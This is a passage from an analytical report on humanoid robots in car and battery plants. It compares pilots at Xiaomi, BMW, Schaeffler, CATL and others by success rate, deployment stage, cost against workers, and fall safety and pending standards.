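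Two suppliers have gone further than most carmakers. After its own pilot, Schaeffler, which makes bearings and other car parts, plans to use at least 1,000 AEONs over seven years, an average of about 143 new robots a year. According to the title of Koetsier's interview, they will work in one factory, but Hexagon's announcement has them across Schaeffler's global network, and Robert also spoke of several factories. Schaeffler will also supply Hexagon with actuators, the motor units that move the robot's joints, so it profits from AEON's success as both a seller and a user.

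Galaxy General says its Galbot S1 passed acceptance testing in March 2026 at the battery maker CATL in Ningde and has since replaced workers in moving and picking materials. Formal acceptance is one sign that the robots have reached the fifth stage. To establish that they have, CATL would also need to confirm that no worker stands by to take over and publish how often the robots stop.

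## Tasks, metrics, robot numbers and stage reached, side by side

Carmakers and a few of their suppliers have tried humanoids on at least 20 jobs since 2024, but only four have a published success rate. Three of the four are Xiaomi's, and the fourth is at the battery maker CATL. CATL claims its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI.

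Schaeffler, another supplier, uses a two-legged Digit robot at its plant in Cheraw, South Carolina. The robot carries 25-pound (11 kg) baskets of bearing parts from a stamping press to a washing machine for eight hours a day (IIoT World, 2026).

In the table, stage 1 is a demonstration, 2 is practice, 3 is a supervised trial, 4 is regular shifts and 5 is a permanent station. The 20 jobs exclude agreements with no reported work, such as UBTech's with AJIN.

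| Robot and plant | Task | Robots at work | Longest reported run | Success rate | Cycle time | Interventions | Stage | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, Beijing | Loading nuts for a tightening machine | 2 | 3 hours | 90.2% in March, 98% in July | Within 76 s in March | Not disclosed | 3 | Xiaomi |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | Sorting console panels | 2 | 8 hours | 90% in July, not disclosed for November | Not disclosed | None in November | 3 | Xiaomi, QbitAI |
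| Xiaomi, Beijing | Folding empty bins | 2 | Not disclosed | 90% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | Xiaomi |
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal for welding arms | 1 at a time | 10-hour shifts, 1,250 hours in total | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4 | Figure, BMW |
| Figure 03, BMW Spartanburg | Sequencing parts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | Figure, BMW |
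| Optimus, Tesla | Handling battery cells, other tasks unnamed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | Tesla, The Information |
| Walker S, Nio | Inspection, fitting a badge | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 1 | Nio |
| Walker S Lite and S1, Zeekr | Mostly packing, sorting and carrying | Dozens | 21 days, hours not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | UBTech |
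| Walker models, five other carmakers | "Practical training" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | UBTech |
| AEON, BMW Leipzig | Carrying spoilers | 1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 3 | Hexagon, BMW |
| AEON, BMW Leipzig | Battery assembly | 1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | Hexagon, BMW |
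| AEON, Volvo Ghent | Placing components in fixtures | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | Volvo |
| Apollo, Mercedes-Benz Berlin | Bringing and sorting parts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | Mercedes-Benz |
| Atlas, Hyundai Georgia | Sorting roof racks | 1 filmed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 | Hyundai, *60 Minutes* |
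| IRON, XPeng | Tightening screws | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 at most | XPeng |
| Digit, Toyota Canada | Unloading boxes | 7 | About a year of tests | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4 | Toyota, press reports |
| Digit, Schaeffler | Carrying baskets to a washing machine | 1 | 8 hours a day | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4 | IIoT World |
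| Galbot S1, CATL | Moving and picking materials | Not disclosed | In use since March 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4 | Galaxy General |
| Unnamed humanoids, CATL | Plugging in connectors | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 99% | "Human speed" | Not disclosed | 3 | CATL |
| Nengzai No. 1, SAIC-GM | Positioning battery cells | 1 | In use since March 2026 | Not disclosed | About 2 s | Not disclosed | 4 | Zhiyuan |

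Nengzai No. 1 may not be a humanoid. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid as a robot with a torso, two arms and the ability to move around, even if it has wheels or no head. AEON meets that definition, but nobody has published enough about Nengzai No. 1 to tell whether it does.

The last column shows a weakness of the whole table, which is that nearly all the figures come from a vendor or a customer. Shimel (2026), in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, separates such figures about humanoids from independent ones. At Xiaomi, Tesla, XPeng and Hyundai, the robot's maker and its user belong to the same group, so no separate customer can check the maker's figures. BMW is a separate customer, and Shimel attributes the total of 1,250 hours to it. But Figure published the same total three months before BMW did, so BMW may have repeated the number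 rather than measured it.

### Most of the robots leave the last step to someone or something else

| Kind of task | Jobs | Jobs at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Placing parts for another machine | 5: Xiaomi's nuts, Figure 02, AEON in Ghent, Digit at Schaeffler, Nengzai No. 1 | 3 |
| Sorting and carrying | 10: Xiaomi's panels and bins, Figure 03, Optimus, Walker at Zeekr, AEON's spoilers, Apollo, Atlas, Digit at Toyota, Galbot S1 | 2 |
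| Inspection | 1: Walker at Nio | 0 |
| Fastening or fitting | 3: AEON's batteries, IRON, CATL's connectors | 0 |
| Unknown | 1: Walker at five other carmakers | 0 |

In at least three of the five placing jobs, other equipment processes the part after the robot places it. This equipment tightens Xiaomi's nuts, welds BMW's sheet metal and washes Schaeffler's bearing parts. The fixtures in Ghent and the battery line at SAIC-GM probably work in a similar way, but the companies have not described what happens after the robot lets go. In nine of the ten sorting and carrying jobs, a worker or machine further along uses the part. The exception is bin folding, which the robot finishes itself, though a badly folded bin does not damage a car.

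In about 14 of the 20 jobs, the robot leaves the final operation to a machine or a person. These include all five jobs at stage 4.

Part of the reason is that these jobs demand less of a robot. Jordan and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA estimated the minimum abilities a humanoid needs for four kinds of work. On their scale, level 0 means an ability is missing or completely fixed, and level 4 means it matches or exceeds a person's.

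| Work | Mobility | Manipulation | Cognition | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tending | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Order picking | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Basic maintenance | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unloading trucks | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each number is the level of the most demanding ability in that column. If one grasp in a job needs level 4, manipulation counts as level 4, even if the other grasps are easy. This rule makes sense in a factory, where a robot that can do nine steps out of ten still needs a person for the tenth.

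Machine tending has the lowest requirements because the machine, the parts and the order of steps hardly change. Sequencing is closer to order picking: the robot has to move between racks and share the aisles with people, but the grasping is no harder. Jordan and colleagues did not rate fitting parts on a car. The nearest match is probably basic maintenance, which also involves tools and moving components and needs a higher level of manipulation than machine tending.

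The researchers judged the levels from descriptions of each job and did not include speed or reliability, so a robot can have every ability a station requires and still fail one time in ten. Xiaomi's nut station is probably one of the harder machine-tending jobs, because the ridges inside the nut have to mesh with the pin.

Rivière and Denain reached a similar ranking by reviewing what robots of any shape had done by February 2026. Their highest category, production deployment, included picking up varied items and moving them to a container. Roboticists they interviewed estimated that robots do this in warehouses with over 99% reliability, and possibly 99.9%. They rated inserting small objects precisely three categories lower, at "significant limits in lab", and the robots were typically three to five times slower than people.

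One example is a robot that puts wireless earphones into a charging case, where magnets probably help by pulling the earphones into position. But at Xiaomi's station, the magnetic pin makes the job harder. Insertion tasks that look alike can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, so success at one is weak evidence about another.

CATL's connectors are the main exception to the pattern. They hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots usually handle badly. Rivière and Denain point out that the connectors go into ports that are easy to reach, unlike those inside a cramped computer case. Much of a car's wiring is also hard to reach. In a November 2026 post, IT Home names wire harnesses and cockpit fitting as the two jobs humanoids are unlikely to manage soon. It also mentions a forecast that a carmaker might automate all its assembly by 2030, but gives no evidence for it.

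Mistakes are probably easier to contain when the robot only loads a machine. The plant keeps its approved tightening or welding process, and sensors in the fixture can check the part before the machine starts. If the robot breaks down, a worker can load the same fixture within minutes. Fastening is also hard on the robot, as XPeng found when its robots' hands wore out in about a month.

### Why 90.2%, 99% and 30% to 50% do not form a ranking

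Xiaomi's 90.2% is the measured share of cycles in which both sides of a part were good. Figure's 99% is a target for the share of cycles in which all three parts were in place. UBTech's 30% to 50% is a robot's output relative to a person's.

The success rate of an attempt depends heavily on how many parts it includes. If a robot places each part correctly with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it places *n* parts correctly with probability *pⁿ*. Figure's target of 99% for three parts therefore requires about 99.7% per part, the cube root of 0.99. The same formula can put the companies' percentages on a common basis, assuming that each of Xiaomi's robots placed one nut per cycle.

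| | One part | Two parts together | Three parts together | A kit of 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi in March | 95.0% | **90.2%** | 85.7% | 36% |
| Xiaomi in July | 99.0% | **98.0%** | 97.0% | 82% |
| Figure's target | 99.7% | 99.3% | **99.0%** | 94% |

The published figures are in bold. In March, Xiaomi could have described the same performance as 95% per part or, for a hypothetical kit of 20 parts, as 36% per kit. The gap between Xiaomi's July result and Figure's target is less than one percentage point per part but 12 points per kit.

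Failures may not be independent. A robot that stops in the wrong place may misplace all three sheet-metal parts. If every failure affected all three, 99% per cycle would also mean 99% per part. Figure's target therefore corresponds to between 99% and 99.7% per part.

Figure also set its target for each shift, which is stricter than requiring the same average across shifts. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% would, by chance, fail more than the four times the target permits in about 43% of ten-hour shifts. To meet the target in 19 out of 20 shifts, it would need a true rate of about 99.5%.

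Even if measured in the same unit, the placements would differ in difficulty. BMW allowed an error of 5 mm, whereas Xiaomi's robot has to slide a nut onto a pin at the correct angle.

UBTech's ratio combines speed, mistakes and possibly pauses, so it can be low even when the success rate is high. Outside the car industry, for example, one of Figure's robots sorted packages with a success rate of over 95% in an uncut one-hour video, but it was roughly four times slower than an average worker, according to Rivière and Denain.

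How productive each Xiaomi robot was relative to a worker depends on how many workers normally do the job, which Xiaomi has not said. The line sets the pace at the station, so robots and workers get the same number of castings. In March the two robots completed 90.2% of cycles correctly and workers about 99%, so the pair produced 91% as much as the people at the station. Each robot was therefore 91% as productive as a worker if two workers normally do the job, but only 46% as productive, within UBTech's range, if one worker loads both sides.

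Figure's totals are just as ambiguous. The robots completed about 56% of the cycles that the required pace would allow, but if they were waiting for the line, a worker would also have had to wait and might have produced no more.

### Robots built, ordered, present and at work

| Maker | Built or sold | Ordered | Present in car or parts plants | Working at a station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Not disclosed | No outside sales reported | Not disclosed | 2 at each of two stations |
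| Figure | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 seen at Spartanburg in 2026 | 1 at a time in 2025 |
| Tesla | Several hundred a week in August 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| UBTech | About 2,000 sold since the start of 2024 | 1.4 billion yuan in 2025 | Dozens at Zeekr in March 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Hexagon | Not disclosed | At least 1,000 planned for Schaeffler | 2 at Leipzig | 1 carrying spoilers |
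| Agility | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 7 at Toyota, 1 at Schaeffler | Up to 8 |

The last column adds up to about 14 robots, which did not all work at the same time. This total is a minimum because Tesla, UBTech and CATL have not published their numbers. By comparison, manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures published by the robot maker AGIBOT (2026). AGIBOT shipped about 9,700 of them.

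Shipment figures include robots sold for every purpose. Jordan and colleagues write that one well-known model, the Unitree G1, has few visible uses apart from dancing shows and boxing competitions. It comes with software for walking and balancing, but the buyer has to develop nearly everything else. The sale of such a robot is therefore not evidence of factory work.

UBTech's sales are closer to industry but spread across many sectors. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* lists electronics, semiconductor and aircraft manufacturing among the uses of its Walker robots, along with car plants and logistics. Production plans are even weaker evidence than sales. In 2025 UBTech planned an annual capacity of 5,000 industrial humanoids by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027. KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026) reports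 that by August 2026 the company's production target for that year was 10,000, but its sales were far behind.

A robot in a plant may also be there only to collect data. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* (2026) makes this point about Tesla's Optimus and calls the programme the least verified of the large ones.

Even a busy station can have more robots than are working at any one time, because their batteries run down during a shift. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to 12, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. A plant that can't interrupt a station therefore needs a spare robot or a quick battery change. Independent measurements are rare, but Fraunhofer IPA (2026) found that a Unitree G1 lasted 1 hour and 49 minutes in a mixture of standing and walking. At that rate, a fully charged G1 would need four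 battery changes to finish an eight-hour shift. None of the 20 jobs is known to use a G1, so the result is only a rough guide to the robots in car plants.

### The stage each pilot reached

| Stage | Job | Deciding evidence | Why it is not one stage higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walker S, Nio | A video of a test | No reported training programme in the plant |
| 2 | Xiaomi, bins | A success rate from the plant | No duration or comparison with line pace |
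| 2 | Figure 03 | Work with real containers and a trolley | BMW has not said that the sorted parts reach the line |
| 2 | Optimus | Supervised areas, mostly for data collection | Tesla has not named a station on live production |
| 2 | Walker, Zeekr | Dozens of robots in named areas | UBTech has not said that the parts went into cars for sale |
| 2 | Walker, five other carmakers | "Practical training" | No stated production task or duration |
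| 2 | AEON, batteries | Work in BMW's "Innovation Garage" | The move into the factory was still to come |
| 2 | AEON, Ghent | Training on two fixtures | Volvo plans the wider pilot for 2027 |
| 2 | Apollo | Tasks at a test site | The site is separate from the production lines |
| 2 | Atlas | Film of sorting in the plant | Hyundai plans regular use from 2028 |
| 2 at most | IRON | Screw-tightening trials | The hands wore out too quickly |
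| 3 | Xiaomi, nuts | Three hours at line pace | No series of regular shifts |
| 3 | Xiaomi, panels | A full eight-hour shift | Only one reported shift, with staff on standby |
| 3 | AEON, spoilers | The pilot phase began in June | No running totals of hours or parts |
| 3 | CATL, connectors | A claimed success rate and speed in use | No hours or totals |
| 4 | Figure 02 | 1,250 hours, with ten-hour shifts | Figure withdrew the robots |
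| 4 | Digit, Toyota | A year of tests, then a paid contract | No evidence that production depends on the robots |
| 4 | Digit, Schaeffler | Eight hours of work a day | No uptime or formal acceptance |
| 4 | Galbot S1 | Acceptance testing, according to its maker | CATL has not confirmed that no worker stands by |
| 4 | Nengzai No. 1 | Reported use on the line since March | No count of shifts or batteries |

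Several of these placements depend on a company's own claims. The work on spoilers in Leipzig would drop to stage 2 if BMW did not fit them to cars for sale, and Nengzai No. 1 would drop to stage 3 if it had worked only occasionally. A single confirmed fact could move Figure 03 or the robots at Zeekr up to stage 3. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Deployment Tracker (2026)* reports a similar lack of evidence for Apollo's maker, Apptronik, and describes most of the public evidence as pilots and preparation, without clear figures for uptime or throughput.

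Schaeffler's Digit is probably the closest to stage 5. The employee who used to move the baskets now inspects parts, so the plant has given the robot the whole job. But that employee is still at the plant and could presumably return to the old task. The robot also works inside a Plexiglas cage to meet federal safety rules, and it stops to charge between two four-hour periods.

Xiaomi, by contrast, mainly needs more running time. Its panel sorting would reach stage 4 if the robots repeated the November shift every working day for several weeks. They would not need any new ability, although faults that did not show up in one shift might appear.

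A robot at a higher stage is not necessarily a better robot. Digit unloads similar boxes at Toyota, which is easier than fitting soft panels into narrow slots. Figure 02 worked for far longer than Xiaomi's robots, but its success rate could have been higher or lower.

Rivière and Denain use a different scale, on which production deployment requires proven economic value as well as adequate safety and quality. On that scale, most of the jobs at stages 3 and 4 would count only as pilot deployments. Of these jobs, only Schaeffler's has a published cost comparison. IIoT World puts the robot at $10 to $25 an hour and an entry-level employee at about $20, so Schaeffler may be saving money or losing it.

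### The figures that would make pilots comparable

Standards bodies and research institutes are working on tests for humanoids, but these mostly measure the robot rather than its work at a station. In April 2026 the American standards agency NIST proposed testing humanoids on basic movement and handling tasks. According to NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, the last rigorous comparison between humanoids was at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for which NIST designed the tests in 2013 and 2014. NIST plans to combine the results of the new tests and protect manufacturers' identities where necessary, so a carmaker might learn what the best robots can do without learning which robots they are.

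Fraunhofer IPA offers tests in six areas, including basic and complex abilities, safety and energy use. It found that a collision with the G1 could produce a force of more than 500 newtons, far above the permitted pain thresholds. That measurement is useful to a plant that wants people and robots to work side by side, but it does not predict how many parts a robot will place in a shift. China's 2026 framework for humanoid standards may come closer to predicting this, because it focuses on task success in particular settings, according to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*.

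Six numbers would be enough to compare most pilots, so carmakers do not have to wait for a standard. Xiaomi and Figure have already published some of these numbers.

| Figure | Xiaomi's nuts, March | Figure 02 at BMW |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one attempt, and the time allowed | Both sides, 76 s | Three parts, 84 s |
| Robots and workers assigned, including spares and supervisors | 2 robots, workers not disclosed | 1 robot at a time, the rest not disclosed |
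| Planned hours and hours worked | 3 hours worked, planned hours not disclosed | 1,250 hours worked, planned hours not disclosed |
| Attempts, and successes without help | Only a percentage | About 30,000 cycles, successes not disclosed |
| Successes within the time allowed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Interventions, including remote control | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Leaving out any of these would hide a particular weakness. Without the planned hours, a robot that spends a fifth of its shift charging looks as good as one that never stops. Without the number of workers, a station with two robots and a full-time technician could seem to save labour. Companies should publish counts rather than percentages, so that anyone can recalculate the success rate per part or per hour and estimate the margin of error. Stating whether the parts went into products for sale would also settle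 many doubtful cases between stages 2 and 3.

A buyer would also need to know about service life, maintenance and total cost, which Jordan and colleagues recommend considering. Ideally, a plant or an outside inspector should do the counting. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) similarly recommends checking robots against external measurements during repeated, monitored work instead of relying on single demonstrations.

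The run also has to be long enough to establish the success rate. If a robot makes 300 attempts without a failure, there is 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99%. At Xiaomi's fastest pace, that would take 6 hours and 20 minutes. Showing a rate above 99.9%, the upper estimate for warehouse picking, would take 3,000 attempts without a failure, or about eight shifts of eight hours each. Lei Jun's standard of 10,000 successes in a row would take 26 shifts, just over a month of working days.

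## Whether a human-shaped robot is the right tool for these jobs

Many kinds of machine could load a fixture or sort parts into a rack, so a carmaker that buys a humanoid for these jobs is assuming that a human shape helps. The usual argument is that engineers laid out car plants for people. Racks, aisles and fixtures suit a person's reach and width, so a robot of similar size and shape might take over a station without any building work. Yue Hu, who heads a robotics laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada, makes this case in IBM's *The rise of robotics in the auto industry*.

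Carmakers also want robots that can change jobs. Renault Group has 11,000 conventional robot arms, each dedicated to a single task. Lu Peng of FAW told Gasgoo that such robots follow fixed programs and understand little of their surroundings. Even the models designed to work beside people, he said, either stay in enclosed areas or slow down so much that output suffers. Lu builds cars rather than selling robots, so his complaint is more credible than a vendor's. But humanoids may not do better. Schaeffler's Digit also works in an enclosure, and none of the carmakers appears to have published how long a humanoid takes to switch stations.

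The third reason is staffing. Carmakers say they have trouble keeping workers in basic jobs like sorting parts, according to The Star. Wan Xin of UQI, UBTech's logistics joint venture, says the shortage is concentrated in assembly, picking and inspection, where people bend and stand for long periods. He also forecasts worldwide demand for more than five million humanoids, but UQI would profit from that demand, so his forecast is weak evidence. The shortage isn't universal. When General Motors installed about 50 new robot arms at its Factory Zero in Detroit in June 2026, 1,300 workers there were still laid off, according to Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026).

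### GM's arms and Renault's headless robot

Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the New York Times in August 2026 that "humanoids are a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem." He argued that there are often simpler and cheaper ways to automate basic tasks like sorting parts. MIT News also quotes him as calling the prospect of humanoids changing the car industry "quite small".

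The numbers are rhetorical, but Armstrong is right that a humanoid has to compete with other machines as well as with workers. *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026) puts the best humanoid demonstrations of parcel sorting at about 1,000 picks an hour, against 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised robots. Shaun Edwards co-founded a company that automates parcel handling, so he has an interest too. Plants have automated the picking and preparing of car parts only sporadically, though, and would presumably have done more if cheap machines could sort parts everywhere.

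GM is the most openly sceptical of the large carmakers. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, formerly of Tesla, says hands are very useful in a car plant but "it's not clear that legs are", and that wheels can be much more useful. His colleague David Richardson questioned the overall value of humanoids in Axios' *GM's practical approach to AI* (2025). GM and NASA developed a humanoid that flew to the International Space Station in 2011. For its factories, GM is training "cobots", robots with arms and hands but no legs that work alongside people. The new arms in Detroit, made by the Japanese company FANUC, help attach components to cars on the assembly line, which no humanoid yet does in regular shifts.

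GM's head of robotics strategy, Mikell Taylor, is more open to the human shape. In McKinsey's *The next act for robotics*, she calls it a good hypothesis to start with, because much factory work needs two hands and good perception. She leaves open whether the robot should have legs, wheels or a fixed torso.

Renault made almost the opposite choice from GM, keeping the legs but leaving out the head and fingers. Its robot Calvin, made by the French company Wandercraft, has large round hands for lifting tyres and carrying panels. Renault's head of production, Thierry Charvet, said he was "not interested in having humanoid robots" and wanted cheap, efficient automation even if it happened to look human, according to Carscoops' *Meet Calvin-40, Renault's Headless, Heavy-Lifting Robot* (2026).

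Charvet favours legs because, he says, a wheeled robot holding 30 kg at the end of its arms would need a very wide base. A rough calculation supports him up to a point. If an 80 kg robot holds the load 60 cm in front of it, their shared centre of gravity moves forward 16 cm. If that centre is a metre above the floor, braking at 2 metres per second squared has the same effect as moving it another 20 cm. The base would have to reach nearly 40 cm towards the load, or be about 75 cm across if the robot also swings the load to either side. A base that wide, roughly the width of a doorway, would be a problem at a cramped workstation but not in an ordinary aisle. A legged robot can keep its balance by leaning back or putting a foot forward instead.

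Calvin is still an early project. InsideEVs described the first robot as "already hard at work" putting tyres on a conveyor, but Renault says it is testing Calvin at its Douai plant, where the robot picks up two tyres at a time, about 30 kg. Renault plans to have about ten in place by the end of 2026 and 350 in French and Spanish factories by the end of 2027. It says the remaining problems are robustness and keeping pace with a fast production line, the two things a short trial reveals least about. Renault owns a stake in Wandercraft, so its choice of supplier was not neutral.

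### Figure's claim about sequencing

Figure answers Armstrong most directly. It says its sequencing work at BMW is "structurally infeasible to solve with traditional, fixed automation" or with a six-axis arm, because the parts shift in their containers and the robot also has to pull a heavy cart.

Parts that shift position are a good reason to use cameras and learned control, but neither requires a human shape. Neuromeka's robot used learned controllers to handle loose cables with two arms and no legs. The cart is an even weaker reason to use a humanoid, because BMW already has driverless vehicles that could bring it to a stationary pair of arms. Figure is probably right about an arm that only repeats stored movements, but its claim is too broad if it includes every machine without legs.

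Taylor uses Kiva Systems, which became Amazon Robotics, as an example of how much a company can gain by rearranging the work instead. Kiva built machines that brought shelves to workers who stood still, rather than robots that walked the warehouse aisles as people did. Taylor thinks car production is probably due for a similar rethink, though she points out that it is harder to rearrange. Warehouses run many jobs in parallel, while a car line is a single sequence in which one change can affect everything after it.

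This suggests that humanoids make more sense in old plants than in new ones. In an existing hall, a robot that can use the racks as they are could avoid months of disruption. A company designing a new hall can arrange the racks to suit fixed arms or wheeled robots.

### When a humanoid costs less than a worker

The best published price data come from a stock-market listing filing by Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit. A new Digit costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Over the five-year working life that Agility assumes, this comes to $80,000 a year, compared with about $107,000 a year to rent one. The purchase price is realistic, since Agility charged one buyer $210,000 each for five robots, although that buyer was also an investor in the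 company, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026).

For the worker, Autoline puts the total cost of a member of the United Auto Workers union at about $140,000 a year. No carmaker has published the other inputs, so the calculation assumes that:

- the robot does 50% of a worker's output, the top of UBTech's range for its own robots
- one technician, who costs as much as a worker, looks after five robots
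- the robot works two shifts a day, on tasks that several robots can share.

On each shift the robot then replaces half a worker but takes up a fifth of a technician, a net saving of 0.3 of a worker. Over two shifts that is 0.6 of a worker, or $84,000 a year, against $80,000 for the robot. In general, the robot pays for itself if

*yearly robot cost < shifts × yearly worker cost × (output share − supervision share)*

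The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Robot's yearly cost | Net labour saved | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $80,000 | $84,000 | +$4,000 |
| One shift a day | $80,000 | $42,000 | −$38,000 |
| 30% of a worker's output | $80,000 | $28,000 | −$52,000 |
| 80% of a worker's output | $80,000 | $168,000 | +$88,000 |
| One technician for two robots | $80,000 | $0 | −$80,000 |
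| One technician for 50 robots | $80,000 | $134,000 | +$54,000 |
| Working life of two years | $146,000 | $84,000 | −$62,000 |
| Robot price of $100,000 | $60,000 | $84,000 | +$24,000 |
| Worker costs $54,000 a year | $80,000 | $32,000 | −$48,000 |

A robot's output and the supervision it needs matter more than its price. If a technician can look after only two robots that each do half a worker's job, the robots save no labour and can't pay for themselves at any price. Edwards believes one person could supervise 50 or more robots by stepping in only for unusual cases. That is plausible for sorting parcels, but nobody has shown it in a car plant.

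The last row uses Sankar's estimate of $24 to $28 an hour for American warehouse labour. Many of the jobs humanoids do in car plants are closer to warehouse work than to skilled assembly. Under the other starting assumptions, even a free robot would lose money compared with employing such a worker, because deployment and maintenance alone would cost $40,000 a year.

Cheaper robots would still help. Hyundai Motor Group expects the cost of making an Atlas to fall from $140,000 to $30,000 once it has made more than 50,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. If Digit's price fell to $30,000, the yearly gain in the starting case would rise to $38,000. Raising the robot's output from 50% to 62% would have the same effect.

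More optimistic calculations tend to leave out the difficult inputs. Autoline compares a $150,000 robot with two workers and finds that it pays for itself in a little over six months, but only if it matches a worker on both shifts and needs no maintenance or supervision. Under the starting assumptions above, the same robot would take about three and a half years to pay for itself, including deployment. Sankar calculates that a rented Digit matches the cost of warehouse labour at about 330 hours a month, or two shifts, if it does as much work per hour as a person. At half that output, it would have to work about 650 of the 730 hours in a month.

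A five-year life is also uncertain. Agility wrote down $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, which Sankar reads as a sign that older robots were retiring early. In XPeng's trial, robots' hands wore out after about a month of tightening screws, which the company had thought was the easiest job to hand over, according to Electrek (2025). A robot hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025). If "several" means three, replacing one hand every month for a year would cost as much as employing 36 workers for that year.

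Prices are lower in China, where UBTech earned about 641,000 yuan per robot in the first half of 2026. Under the same assumptions about output, supervision and shifts, a robot at that price would break even over five years against a worker who costs about 214,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) a year, excluding any maintenance not covered by the price. American plants can't easily buy at these prices because the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of Chinese humanoids in July 2026.

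These figures exclude stoppages. Taylor says a car plant can lose thousands of dollars for every second that something is down. At $2,000 a second, two seconds of downtime would cancel the yearly gain in the starting case. This is a strong reason to begin with sorting and carrying, where a small stock of parts can cover a delay.

### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

The argument that humanoids fit existing stations assumes they can work near people, which is difficult because they have to balance. An emergency stop can cut power to a conventional arm because the arm is bolted down. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a walking humanoid falls if it loses power, which may be more dangerous than the problem that prompted the stop.

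A 70 kg robot, about the weight of Figure 02, with its centre of gravity 90 cm above the floor would release about 600 joules in a fall, as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from three metres. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so it releases 16 times the energy.

The alternative is to keep the motors powered while the robot lowers itself. Digit crouches when it detects a possible safety problem and curls up on the floor before it powers off, according to FutureParty, a newsletter citing The Information. But a controlled descent takes time and relies on sensors, software and leg motors that may have caused the emergency. For example, a robot with a failed knee motor may not be able to crouch.

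Robot makers have admitted the safety problem. Tech Briefs reported that Melonee Wise, speaking as Agility's chief product officer, said humanoids lacked even the basic red button that stops a robot. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, was standing close to a Digit when it fell several years ago. He has not gone near a walking one since, according to *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*.

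Keeping people out of reach of a falling robot would take up much of the space that a human shape is supposed to save. A robot 1.7 m tall can hit anything within about that distance when it topples, an area of roughly nine square metres. A robot on a sufficiently wide wheeled base stays upright without power, which strengthens GM's case for wheels. At the cramped workstations where Charvet wants legs, a nearby worker would have little room to get out of the way.

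A safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It will apply to the robot itself, and a separate Part 2 will cover installing robots for particular applications. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that a person steers remotely to record training data could fall outside it.

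Drew reports in *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* that robot makers disagree about how strict safety rules should be. Strict rules could keep most current humanoids behind fences, while loose ones would leave each plant to judge how a robot might fall. A Chinese draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, some of them on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

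Work on the ISO standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, which supplies robot parts and is helping to draft the standard. If the committee keeps to that timetable, Part 1 will appear around July 2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, forecasts that humanoids will leave their safety cages before then, by about April 2028.
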